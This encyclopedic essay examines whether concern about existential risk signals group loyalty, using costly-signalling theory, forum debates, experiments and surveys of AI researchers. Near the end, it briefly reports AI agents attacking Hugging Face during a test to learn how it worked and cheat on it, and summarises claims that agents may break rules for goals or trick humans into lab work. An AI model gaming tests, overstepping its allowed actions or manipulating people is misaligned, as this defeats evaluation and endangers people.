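# Is concern about existential risk a signal of loyalty, and can that be tested?

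## Existential-risk concern and costly signals

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. A fairly small number of people treat such risks as among the most important problems in the world. Some observers suspect that these people hold or voice their concern partly because it shows that they belong to a group that values it and are loyal to that group. This idea, the signalling hypothesis, appears in forum comments and talks, and it borrows from arguments by the economist Robin Hanson and the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby about the social uses of belief. Nobody seems to have tested it directly on people who worry about existential risk.

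### Existential risk, longtermism and the people concerned

The standard definition of existential risk, given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002, is a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The part about potential makes this definition broad. In 2013 Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the fullest control over nature that humanity could achieve, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that this puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technical progress. They suspect that few people would see the two as equally bad.

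Longtermism is a moral view, distinct from a fear of extinction. MacAskill's *'Longtermism'* (2019), a forum post that he amended in 2021, defines it as the claim that making the long-run future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". The strong version calls this "the key moral priority". *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) uses almost the same wording for the basic view. The EA Forum's topic page derives it from three claims: that future people matter morally, that most people who will ever live are still to come unless intelligent life from Earth dies out early, and that people today can predictably influence whether those people exist and how well their lives go. Someone can reject all three claims and still fear extinction because it would kill everyone now alive.

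Concern about existential risk is concentrated in a few overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The word "longtermism" caught on there after MacAskill coined it in 2017, according to The Conversation's *Longtermism*. The rationalists gather around LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. AI safety researchers work to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and many of them also belong to the other two communities.

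Concern about existential risk is older than any of these groups. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date effective altruism's influence on the study of existential risk to the years after 2009. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had already founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because the consequences of their work alarmed them. In 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

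### Three things that "concern" can mean

Concern about existential risk can mean putting a high probability on a catastrophe or thinking that humanity's survival matters enormously. It can also mean talking about the subject, giving money to it or working on it. People often have one of these kinds of concern without the others.

Anna, a hypothetical person, puts the chance of extinction this century at 10 per cent and counts only the deaths of people alive today, so her expected loss is 800 million of 8 billion lives. Ben, also hypothetical, puts the chance at 1 per cent but also counts everybody who would otherwise have been born. Cremer and Kemp cite a low-range estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity never leaves Earth. One per cent of that is 100 trillion lives, about 125,000 times Anna's figure. Ben thinks extinction is a tenth as likely as Anna does, but by his own reckoning he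 has far more reason to change career. Yet Anna may post about extinction every day, while Ben has never mentioned it to anyone.

A motive can therefore explain one part of a person's concern without explaining the others. Anna might have reached her 10 per cent estimate by reading technical papers and still post about it because her friends approve. Ben might have adopted his view of future generations from people he admired, but reached his probability by examining the evidence carefully. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field conflates these parts by tying the study of how extinction might happen to one ethical view of why it would be bad. Anyone trying to explain the concern by its social rewards can make the same mistake, by showing that people *talk* about extinction to please their friends and concluding that their probability estimates have the same source.

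Talk and action are also the only parts of concern that other people can see. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) reserved the word "signal" for observable characteristics that a person can alter. Public statements, donations and careers fit this definition, but a private probability estimate does not, because others cannot observe it and people probably cannot alter their beliefs at will. If loyalty shapes the estimate, it probably does so indirectly, for instance because people come to believe what they say often enough.

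### How a costly signal works

A costly signal is an act that informs others about a hidden trait because it is more costly, or less rewarding, for those who lack the trait. In Spence's example, an employer cannot see how good an applicant is, but can see how much education the applicant has. Weaker workers are worth 1 to the employer and stronger workers are worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost a weaker worker *y* and a stronger worker only *y*/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to everyone with at least *y*\* units and a wage of 1 to everyone else.

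Weaker workers will skip the education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. Stronger workers will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and each new round of hires confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are better. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 doesn't improve the sorting and only makes education more expensive for the stronger workers.

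The same reasoning carries over to loyalty. Write *B* for the benefit of being trusted, *c*_L for what the signal costs a loyal person and *c*_D for what it costs a disloyal one. The signal separates the two kinds of people when the benefit of being trusted exceeds its cost to the loyal and falls short of its cost to the disloyal:

*c*_L < *B* < *c*_D

Suppose that a group's trust is worth 10 to a member, and that the signal is telling one's colleagues at work that AI may end humanity. A loyal member, who cares little what outsiders think, loses 6 from their ridicule. A disloyal member, who wants to keep outsiders' good opinion, loses 14. Speaking leaves the loyal member 4 ahead but would leave the disloyal member 4 behind, so only loyal members speak, and the group can safely trust anyone who does.

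Now suppose the opinion becomes respectable, and the cost of voicing it drops to 2 for the loyal and 4 for the disloyal. The loyal gain 8 by speaking and the disloyal gain 6, so everybody speaks. The same happens whenever both costs are below 10, as long as the group still gives speakers trust worth 10. The group then can't learn anything about someone's loyalty from hearing them voice the worry.

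The talk could continue past that point. If half the members are loyal and the group notices that everyone says the same thing, it might halve its trust, to 5. That is still more than either cost, so if the group takes silence as a sign of disloyalty, every member does better by speaking. (With costs of 6 and 9, the cut would discourage people from speaking, and the group could settle into a state where all the loyal members and a few of the disloyal ones speak.) Spence found the same pattern in his job market model, where a requirement that everyone meets can convey no information and still persist because anyone who ignored it would earn less. So a person could voice concern about extinction for fear of looking disloyal, even in a group where doing so no longer shows who is loyal.

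Biologists came to the idea of costly signals through the peacock's tail. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that the tail works as a test of a male's quality. It makes him easier for predators to spot and slower to escape, so a male who survives with a very large tail is probably of high quality, and a peahen who prefers large tails gets a good mate. A weak male could not bluff because he could not carry the burden. Zahavi offered this as a hypothesis and said his examples did not prove it.

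Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue against the textbook account, which many people took from Zahavi, that signals are honest *because* they are costly. In the mathematical model that supposedly vindicated Zahavi, published by Alan Grafen in 1990, signals stay honest because an increase in display costs low-quality males more than high-quality ones. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, argue more generally that signals stay honest because cheating costs more than it brings in. The signal may cost an honest sender nothing. In the example above, costs of 0 for the loyal and 14 for the disloyal would separate them just as well as 6 and 14 did. So would a cost of 8 for everybody, if trust were worth 10 to people who mean to stay in the group and only 5 to people who will drift away within a year.

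A researcher's large pay cut to work on AI safety doesn't show that her concern about existential risk is a signal of loyalty, and a blogger who gave up nothing may still be signalling. The test is whether a disloyal person in the same position would have lost more or gained less by doing the same.

The difference in cost must also depend on loyalty in particular. Spence noted that a characteristic may be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others, because its cost may vary with one ability and not with another. Here, the cost could depend on conviction instead. Somebody persuaded by the arguments will find it easier to voice them, whether or not they care about the group. An audience that hears them might learn that they are sincere, but not whether they would stick by their friends.

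There is some experimental evidence that people sort themselves roughly as the theory predicts, though it comes from the general American public and does not concern existential risk. *The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* (Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki, 2023) reports four preregistered studies with 1,440 people. Participants played a game in which four players could each put money into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so the group did best if everyone gave, but each player did better by holding back. In the first study, 337 people, each with $2, chose between a group whose members had to burn some of their money as a sign of commitment and a group with no such rule. Players identified as cooperators in an earlier round chose the money-burning group with an estimated probability of 42 per cent, against 26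 per cent for selfish players.

The larger sacrifice was worse at separating cooperators from selfish players, the opposite of what Lang and colleagues had predicted. When joining the signalling group meant burning 30 cents, cooperators and selfish players chose it at about the same rate (38 and 33 per cent). Most of the sorting came from the version in which people burned 5 cents. In the last study, the experimenters assigned people to the signalling group instead of letting them choose, and those people did not become more cooperative, so at least in this game the signal revealed commitment rather than creating it. The stakes were tiny and the players were strangers, so the results are weak evidence about careers and friendships, but they are a reason to doubt that a more extreme sacrifice is always a better signal.

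### Motives and functions

Even if voicing concern about extinction does separate loyal people from disloyal ones, that wouldn't explain why people voice it. Spence remarked that a student who goes to university because it pays "need not think of himself as signaling".

Some people may consciously talk about extinction to win the group's trust. The best evidence would be their own words, in private messages or in a frank account after leaving the group, or a habit of telling the group one thing and their family another. An unconscious motive is harder to detect because the person would sincerely deny it. An investigator would have to show that the person's concern rises and falls with the audience or the reward for expressing it while the arguments and evidence available to them stay the same, and that they do not notice the change.

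The function of a trait or practice is an effect that explains why it persists, and it need not be anyone's motive. Communities that habitually professed a shared worry may have held together better, and so lasted longer, than communities that did not. Or human evolution may have favoured people who readily adopted their allies' beliefs. Either could be true of a group whose members think only about the risks. Testing this would require historical or comparative evidence that groups or individuals with the practice outlasted those without it, and that they did so because the practice displayed loyalty. Evidence that the practice displays loyalty would not be enough on its own.

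Számadó and colleagues accuse biologists of this kind of confusion. Researchers measured the energy an animal spends on a display and assumed this showed how much the display reduces the animal's survival and reproduction, which it may not. With existential risk, it is easy to make a similar mistake by observing that the worry binds a group together and concluding that its members worry in order to belong.

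### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the signalling hypothesis is that loyalty adds to existential-risk concern, and the strong form is that the concern would largely vanish without the social reward. Both are claims about what would happen if the reward disappeared while the arguments and evidence stayed the same. Suppose Anna's friends lost all interest in whether she worried about extinction, but the same papers were still available to her. If her estimate of the risk fell from 10 per cent to 8, the weak form would be right about it. If it fell to 0.1 per cent and she stopped reading the papers, the strong form would be right.

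How bold either claim is depends on which part of concern it describes. The weak form is close to a truism when it is about talk, since nearly everyone talks more about things their friends approve of. The strong form is a very large claim when it is about probability estimates, and evidence for the weak claim about talk gives it almost no support. Even the strong form would not show that the estimates are wrong, because a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Assuming that it does is called the genetic fallacy.

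The atomic scientists are a small difficulty for the strong form of the signaling claim. They feared for the human race decades before the effective altruist and rationalist communities existed, so fear of extinction in general cannot depend on those communities' approval. That approval could still sustain the fear in many of the people who hold it now. The scientists also wanted their colleagues' respect, and the worry may have a different cause today than it did in 1945.

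## The case that the concern signals loyalty

In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Robin Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler argue that people often claim one motive while acting mostly on a more selfish one, frequently the desire to show off. In charity, for example, people give more when somebody is watching or has asked them to, and they prefer to help people who are nearby and easy to picture. Somebody who only wanted to do as much good as possible would not give that way.

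Hanson explains medicine in a similar way in *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)* (2018), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He argues that people push others to get treatment because it shows that they care. Neither the patient nor anyone watching knows which treatments work, so nobody pays much attention to whether they do. Protecting humanity from extinction looks even more open to this problem. People can at least see whether a patient recovers. A century without an extinction will look much the same whichever projects helped to prevent one, so someone who wants to look caring can support almost any project that sounds protective.

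Hanson thinks people would try harder to do things that work if their audience knew more. Effective altruists try to be that kind of audience, and anyone who wants to impress them probably has to read the arguments and answer objections. So wanting to impress people could make someone's estimate of the risk better or worse, depending on the audience. At a 2015 effective altruism conference in San Francisco, Hanson challenged the members to consider whether altruism is anything more than social signalling.

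His general theory gives little reason to single out concern about existential risk. He told Cowen that signalling accounts for "well over 90 percent" of human behaviour in a rich society, though Cowen had asked for a quick and dirty answer, so it would be unfair to rely on the exact number. If that is right, worrying about extinction is probably signalling, but so is mocking people who worry about it. The theory also has some trouble explaining why, if donors like to help people near home, some of them care so much about people who may live thousands of years from now. A defender of the signalling hypothesis has to say that these donors have an unusual audience, which rewards them for caring about distant people.

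Hanson connects showing off with loyalty. He told Cowen that people are especially willing to claim moral superiority on behalf of their group, and that doing so shows loyalty to the group. A person who says "we worry about all future generations and most people don't" is making such a claim.

### An argument on LessWrong in 2010

A commenter had applied the signalling idea to existential risk five years before Hanson's talk. In the LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), Jonah S., then a graduate student in mathematics, complained that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was putting people off the subject by making grand claims about his own importance. Jonah S. later added that his picture of Yudkowsky's organisation had been unrepresentative when he wrote the post.

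In the discussion, the commenter timtyler said that hardly anyone cares about existential risk, and that evolution explains why, since organisms can be expected to concentrate on having offspring. He was puzzled that anyone cares at all. His main explanation was that people signal how much they care by caring about the fate of everyone in the world. He added that the end of the world sets off people's alarm instincts unusually strongly, and that people get credit for warning their friends.

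Another commenter replied that they certainly did care, because if no human survived, neither would they. People are afraid of dying, so we don't need a special theory to explain why they fear a catastrophe that would kill them along with everyone else. This reasoning works much better for Anna, who counts only the people alive today, than for Ben, who has future generations in mind.

timtyler quoted a comparison of academic search results to show how few people care about extinction. The scientific name for beetles got 245,000 hits, and "human extinction" got fewer than 1,200. But this fits poorly with his own explanation, that worrying about extinction is an easy way to look caring, because more people would presumably do it if that were true. The obvious fix is to say that only a few audiences reward the worry. The theory then becomes one about fitting in with a particular group, which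 is much closer to loyalty than looking kind is.

One commenter thought that even if timtyler was right that signalling causes people to express concern, the concern could be just as genuine. The commenter compared this to compatibilism, the view that a person can act freely even though earlier events determined the action. For example, someone might have started to fear extinction because their friends approved of that fear, and now lie awake worrying about it.

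I would be hard to disagree with that as a point of logic, but timtyler objected that it leaves out what listeners care about.

The theory holds that people signal a wish to save the world for selfish reasons, so anyone who accepts it will trust their altruism less. He also said the theory is unlikely to appeal to the people sending the signals. That may be true, but they would also reject the theory if it were false, so their dislike of it isn't evidence either way.

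### Why an unusual belief makes a better badge

In *Coalitional Instincts*, John Tooby (2017) offers a reason why a group might reward a strange worry over a sensible one. He argues that humans evolved to form coalitions because people without one were at everybody else's mercy. To join one, you have to show that you support it over its rivals. Ordinary truths are useless for this because "any honest person might say them". Unusual and exaggerated claims work better, since outsiders have no reason to make them. His examples include supernatural beliefs, conspiracies and "alarmism".

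Suppose half the people in a room belong to a group. If 95 per cent of members and 90 per cent of outsiders would say that smoking causes cancer, hearing someone say it raises the chance that they are a member from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent. If 60 per cent of members and 2 per cent of outsiders would say that AI will probably kill everyone, hearing someone say so raises the chance from 50 per cent to about 97 per cent.

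How strongly a statement signals membership depends on how much more often members make it than outsiders do, whether or not it is true. In early 1939, someone who correctly said that a single bomb could destroy a city was quite likely to be a nuclear physicist. Simler claims in *Religious Beliefs are Shibboleths* that only crazy beliefs can distinguish the members of a religious community. That seems too strong, because an obscure truth or a technical vocabulary could also distinguish them.

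Tooby's argument applies only if outsiders have no independent reason to profess the belief. That is plausible for the doctrine of the Trinity, but it is disputed for existential risk, because people who worry about it say that anybody could reach the same view by reading the arguments. So someone who uses Tooby's argument to explain the worry has already assumed that the arguments for worrying are weak, and can't use the explanation to show that they are.

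His account does make some predictions. He claims that people lose interest in a moral cause once everyone agrees with it, because it no longer makes their rivals look bad, citing slavery as an example. A group that used fear of extinction as a badge should therefore lose interest in it, or move on to more extreme versions, as the fear became respectable. People who are simply afraid should be glad when others share their fear. Jonah S. wanted more people to take existential risk seriously and wanted its advocates to sound less outlandish, which would be strange if he were protecting a badge. But he was criticising the community's best-known writer, and one participant in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* answered that he would rather have a few really good rationalists as allies than a lot of mediocre ones.

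Tooby also predicts that groups built around factual claims will find it hard to change their minds. A political party united by supernatural beliefs can revise its views on economics without anyone seeming disloyal. But when the shared belief is itself factual, a member who questions it risks losing their job and friends. The 2010 discussion contains anecdotes on both sides. One commenter complained that the community often treats people who still disagree after reading Yudkowsky's long series of essays as too stupid to understand. Others said that critics got a good hearing, and pointed to the high scores readers gave to comments disagreeing about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. These anecdotes are weak evidence because they are a few people's impressions of their own website.

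### Sincere beliefs that work as signals

So far the argument is mostly about what people say, and someone could voice the right opinions without believing them. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser thinks that beliefs themselves can be signals. If so, loyalty could influence how probable a person thinks an existential catastrophe is, as well as what they say about it.

People infer what others believe from what they say and do, and treat them accordingly, so beliefs have a social value apart from their accuracy. In *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, Funkhouser (2021) argues that some beliefs acquire the function of revealing information that influences these observers, and that such beliefs are subject to other standards as well as truth and evidence. On the website for his book project *The Signaling Mind*, he says they are both genuine beliefs and literal signals. He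 also allows that they can get their function from biological evolution, cultural evolution or learning.

The last point helps the signalling hypothesis with timtyler's puzzle, because the hypothesis no longer has to assume that evolution prepared people to worry about the fate of the species. A newcomer might notice, without putting it into words, that people warm to her when she takes extinction seriously, and gradually start taking it more seriously.

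Wilkins (2018), in *Why Do Believers Believe Silly Things?*, proposes that beliefs which experts or the public find silly are honest markers of group membership because sincere belief is harder to fake. In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, Daniel Williams develops the related hypothesis that groups often embrace beliefs outsiders find absurd to signal commitment. One way this could work is that adopting such a belief makes a person less welcome elsewhere. Her friends in the group can rely on her more because she has fewer places to go.

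This is the best version of the signalling hypothesis. It doesn't require anyone to be lying, and it explains why a group might prefer a belief that makes its members look somewhat less respectable. Its weakness is that people persuaded by the arguments would look almost the same as people whose belief is a signal of loyalty. Funkhouser and Williams give reasons to think that beliefs can work this way, but they don't show that the belief in a high risk of extinction does.

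*Showing our seams*, a published reply to Funkhouser, finds his case persuasive but too narrow, because he leaves out signals that people send to themselves and attitudes that fall short of full belief. Both could apply to concern about existential risk. A donor who tells nobody about a gift might be reassuring herself that she is a good person, so a secret gift wouldn't rule out signalling in this wider sense. And somebody who says the chance of extinction is 10 per cent may half believe it, as people half believe a horoscope.

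### What members pay

Members of these communities make real sacrifices. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in Quillette's *‘Virtue Signalling’ May Annoy Us. But Civilisation Would Be Impossible Without It*, describes young effective altruists who gave away 70 per cent of their income, and computer scientists who left promising careers at technology companies to work on the risks of AI. The donors gave to malaria charities, so their giving is better evidence about effective altruism than about fear of extinction. These sacrifices signal loyalty only if they would be worth making for a loyal member but not for a disloyal one.

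Regular giving does poorly on this test if loyalty means intending to stay. Suppose a member gives $6,000 a year and receives trust worth $8,000 a year to her. She comes out $2,000 ahead each year, whether she stays for one year or ten. When she leaves, she loses the trust and stops giving. So a person who plans to leave soon has as much reason to give as someone who plans to stay for life.

A career change can signal loyalty better because much of the cost comes at the start. Suppose that retraining costs $40,000 and the trust is again worth $8,000 a year. Someone who stays for ten years gets $80,000 of trust and comes out $40,000 ahead, while someone who leaves after two years gets $16,000 and ends up $24,000 behind. Only the first has a reason to retrain for the group's trust. The gap shrinks if the work pays well or if old employers would take the person back.

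But a third person might have no interest in the group and think the work itself is worth $50,000 to her because it might prevent a catastrophe. She would retrain too, even if nobody ever thanked her, and the group couldn't tell her apart from the loyal member. Miller himself argues in Quillette that people could not stand to keep up such sacrifices for long unless they genuinely cared about the cause. If he's right, a career in AI safety is good evidence of conviction but much weaker evidence of loyalty to other people in the field.

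Ridicule is the evidence that best fits the view that the concern signals loyalty, since a loyal member presumably minds it less. Ridicule was common in 2010. Jonah S. reported that most of the smart people he knew who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find his claims credible, and a newcomer wrote that much of the material made his "kook bells go off".

Some people don't mind ridicule, however, and a few enjoy it. Jonah S. quoted an argument that conspiracy theories make people feel important because they seem to have discovered a secret that everyone else is too complacent to see. A commenter made a similar point about existential risk, saying that people who discover it for themselves feel clever, while those who hear about it from a friend feel slightly talked down to. A person with this motive might voice the worry even without a group to be loyal to. He would also tend to lose interest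 once everybody agreed with him, as Tooby's loyal member would, so a loss of interest couldn't show which motive he had.

A sacrifice that helps the group but does nothing to prevent extinction would be a clearer sign of loyalty. One example is defending an unpopular member at the risk of one's own reputation. Believing in the cause is reason enough to give to an AI safety charity, but taking the blame for a colleague makes sense only if you also care about the colleague or about what the group will think of you.

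### Loyalty to humanity or to a community

Concern about existential risk could signal loyalty to humanity or to a few thousand people who read the same websites, and these two hypotheses predict different behaviour.

Loyalty to humanity does not settle what a person should want, though it sounds like the more natural reason to worry about extinction. A critic told Matthew Barnett, who argues for giving AI systems legal autonomy, that he often advocated a morality that benefited neither anyone alive nor his own coalition, and that this was a mistake "or worse". Barnett replied that faster AI progress could speed up medicine and save old people who would otherwise die, though he accepted that this had to be weighed against safety. As far as he felt loyal to any group, he felt much more loyal to all existing humans than to the human species including its possible descendants. If he were to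 extend his coalition to future beings for practical reasons, he saw a stronger case for including AI systems than future humans, since the AI systems would probably be far more powerful.

Two people who are both loyal to humanity could disagree about whether to slow AI down if one is thinking of a grandmother who needs a cure soon and the other of descendants who may never exist. Barnett added that he sees morality mostly as an expression of his preferences, not as a matter of coalitions. His critic evidently did see it partly as a matter of coalitions, and the phrase "or worse" suggests that at least one person treats a view about AI as a sign of whose side someone is on.

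If people voiced concern to show loyalty to humanity, their audience would be more or less everybody, so they would talk about extinction to strangers as readily as to friends. They would also worry more about dangers that involve another side people could join. AI might count as another side, and so might people who would welcome replacement by it, but an asteroid would not. This version therefore predicts more passion about AI than about asteroids when the two are equally likely to cause extinction.

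Tooby's argument implies a serious problem with the idea that concern about existential risk signals loyalty to humanity. Nearly everyone would say that human extinction is bad, so others learn nothing about a person who says so. Everyone belongs to the human race, so a loyal member has no outsiders to distinguish herself from. It is also hard to see how 8 billion people could reward her with their trust.

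Concern about existential risk may signal loyalty to a local community, whose members can offer friendship, work and invitations, and can notice when someone stops talking about the subject. If so, concern should be strongest in front of members and weaker in front of outsiders who find it embarrassing. It should follow the community's priorities when they change, and fade in people who leave. Members should also care about holding the approved views on details, such as which risk comes first and which organisations deserve money, even where these make little difference to anyone's survival.

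The local audience may be quite narrow. In one forum discussion, a member said that reducing existential risk was cooler and higher status among effective altruists and LessWrong readers, and that this biased people at least a little. Another member doubted that this was true of effective altruism as a whole. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the philosopher Peter Singer both had large followings in the movement, but neither had publicly advocated work on existential risk. If the second member was right, newcomers who joined through Singer would have had less to gain from worrying about extinction than those who joined through LessWrong. Comparing the two groups could be informative, although people who already worried about extinction may have been more likely to choose LessWrong.

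The two versions can also combine. A person can talk about humanity to impress their own circle. As Hanson's remark about moral superiority would suggest, caring about everyone who will ever live is a good way to show that one's circle has higher standards than other people. In that case the reward comes from the community, so the test should use the local version's predictions.

### Evidence from games, wars and communes

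The evidence that sacrifices hold groups together comes from people who weren't selected for worrying about extinction. In the money-burning experiments by Lang and colleagues, which had 1,363 participants in total after exclusions, the small fee generally sorted people better than the large one.

The large fee had one success, in the second study, where each group competed with another and the team with the bigger pot took a quarter of its rival's. Only 29 of the 156 people who faced the 30-cent fee paid it, but they contributed 83 per cent of the money they had left, compared with 59 per cent among people who paid the 5-cent fee. When the researchers simulated contests with random teams, those who had paid the larger fee won 78 per cent of the time. These figures are uncertain because so few people paid the larger fee.

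In the third study, players paid the fee from a separate bonus, so it no longer reduced what they could put in the pot. More people, including selfish ones, now paid the 30-cent fee, and the 5-cent fee again sorted people better. The researchers suspect that some selfish players saw the expensive group as a better place to find cooperators to exploit. If something similar happened among people who worry about extinction, a reputation for extreme sacrifice might attract some of the people it was supposed to keep out.

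People who paid to join were also more willing to hurt the rival team. In the second study, 44 per cent of them said they would give up an extra dollar to take two dollars from the rival team's pot, compared with 31 per cent of the others. The gap was similar in the third study. Since paying to join was a signal of loyalty in this game, a supporter of the local version might expect the people who are loudest about extinction to be more hostile to their rivals too. That hostility would be surprising if they were concerned only about everyone's survival.

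Conflict between real groups also seems to go with costly displays. Lang and colleagues describe earlier research by Richard Sosis and others on 60 small-scale societies. Groups that fought more external wars demanded a greater number of costly rituals of their men, and more intense ones, such as scarring and pulling teeth. This is a correlation, and wars might produce harsh customs for reasons unrelated to signaling.

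Sosis and Eric Bressler's 2003 study of 83 nineteenth-century American communes is the best-known evidence on whether such demands help a group last. They counted the burdensome requirements each commune imposed, such as giving up certain foods or possessions, and compared that number with how long the commune survived. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but secular communes with more requirements did not. Religious communes also outlasted secular ones after controlling for the number of requirements, so the requirements can't fully explain the difference.

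This is the kind of evidence that a claim about function needs, because it compares how long groups with different practices survived. But it counts against the signalling hypothesis, because effective altruist and rationalist communities are mostly secular, and sacrifice made no visible difference to how long secular communes survived. Someone could reply that fear of extinction works more like a religious belief than a secular one, but they would have to show more than a few resemblances to religion.

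Even among the religious communes, sacrifice might have worked in another way. Henrich, in *The evolution of costly displays*, argues that people are more likely to adopt a belief when they see others make sacrifices for it. A child who watches her parents give up meat for their faith concludes that their faith is sincere and comes to share it. The commune lasts because the next generation shares the belief, whether or not anyone used the sacrifice to sort loyal members from disloyal ones. A student who watches a respected engineer leave a well-paid job to work on AI safety might likewise conclude that the danger is real.

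## The case that the concern follows from arguments and evidence

People who worry about existential risk usually say that a catastrophe is fairly likely, that it would be extremely bad, and that people can do something to prevent it. Anyone can check these claims without knowing who believes them.

### The argument for worrying

Suppose a donor has $1 billion to spend on preventing extinction. Let *p* be the probability of extinction this century, *N* the number of lives it would cost, and *r* the fraction of the risk that the money would remove. The expected number of lives saved is:

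*p* × *r* × *N*

Say *p* is 10 per cent, *N* is the 8 billion people alive today, and the money cuts the risk to 9.9 per cent. The donor then saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each. GiveWell's top charities need a few thousand dollars to save a life. So a donor who accepts these numbers and wants to save as many lives as possible should spend the money on preventing extinction, whether or not her friends approve.

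A critic can dispute any of the numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which run from below 0.01 per cent for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some estimates are for extinction and others for a permanent loss of control, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. At 0.01 per cent, the same $1 billion saves only 8,000 lives, at $125,000 each, and the donor should buy malaria nets instead.

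A donor should buy malaria nets rather than fund work on extinction risk if the risk is 10 per cent but her money would remove only a ten-thousandth of it, because saving each life by reducing the risk would then cost $12,500. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely can still reasonably ignore it if she doubts that anything would help.

Ben counts future generations, which changes the result enormously. With 10^16 future people, even LeCun's figure of 0.01 per cent gives 10 billion lives saved, at a cost of 10 cents per life.

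The probability is the most disputed of the three numbers. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) sets out the usual argument about AI. Companies are letting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, make more and more decisions. The agents pursue goals that people set but may do something dangerous or illegal along the way. They could do more harm as people give them more power.

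There is some evidence for the middle step. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, mainly to find out how the test worked and cheat on it, according to the investigation described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. This shows that agents sometimes break rules to reach a goal, but not that they could kill everyone.

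Critics focus on that gap. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the prediction can't be falsified. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says that designing a lethal virus isn't enough, because whoever makes it also has to get the ingredients, temperature and order of steps right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answers that a much smarter AI could trick a human into doing the laboratory work.

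Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the percentages aren't based on data. That's a good reason not to take "10 per cent" as a measurement. But a donor still has to decide what to do with her money, and if she ignores the risk because nobody can measure it, she is in effect treating it as close to zero.

All these objections are about viruses, agents and evidence. If Xing is right, everyone should lower their estimate, including people who aren't trying to impress anyone.

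### Sincere believers would pay the same costs

Anyone persuaded by the argument for existential risk would make much the same sacrifices as a loyal member of the group, so we can't tell from the sacrifices alone whether persuasion or loyalty explains the concern.

Suppose an observer thinks a newcomer is equally likely to be motivated by the arguments or by loyalty. If 20 per cent of people with either motive would take a large pay cut to work on AI safety, seeing her take one doesn't change the odds. If 20 per cent of people motivated by the arguments would do it, but only 10 per cent of those motivated by loyalty, the odds become two to one in favour of the arguments; if those percentages are swapped, they become two to one in favour of loyalty. Nobody seems to have measured the real percentages.

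People who defend the worriers' sincerity can't rely on the sacrifices as evidence either. The sacrifices do count against a cruder theory, that the worriers neither believe what they say nor care much about the group.

It is also hard to say which sacrifices a sincere believer would make. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former employees of the big AI companies about these risks. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and stays in his job because he thinks his work reduces it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Both choices make sense for someone who is afraid of AI, since Nanda and Ladish disagree about what would help. Resignation is therefore not a reliable test of sincerity, because Nanda could stay and still mean what he says.

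### Worry outside the community

If all concern about extinction came from a wish to please effective altruists and rationalists, people with no ties to either group would not share it.

The atomic scientists are the clearest counterexample, and their fears came fairly directly from their own work. Beard and Torres report that Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering that radiation causes mutations, joined Russell and Einstein in warning about radioactive fallout. In 1957, Russell and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, started the Pugwash Conferences, which try to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics.

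AI researchers are a more useful comparison today because they can judge at least some of the technical claims. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

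AI Impacts, the organisation behind that survey, ran another in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. SMARTmania reports that 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the experts can't agree on anything, so a non-expert has no consensus to trust. But the disagreement is also a problem for the signalling hypothesis, because there is no obvious number that a loyal AI researcher is supposed to give.

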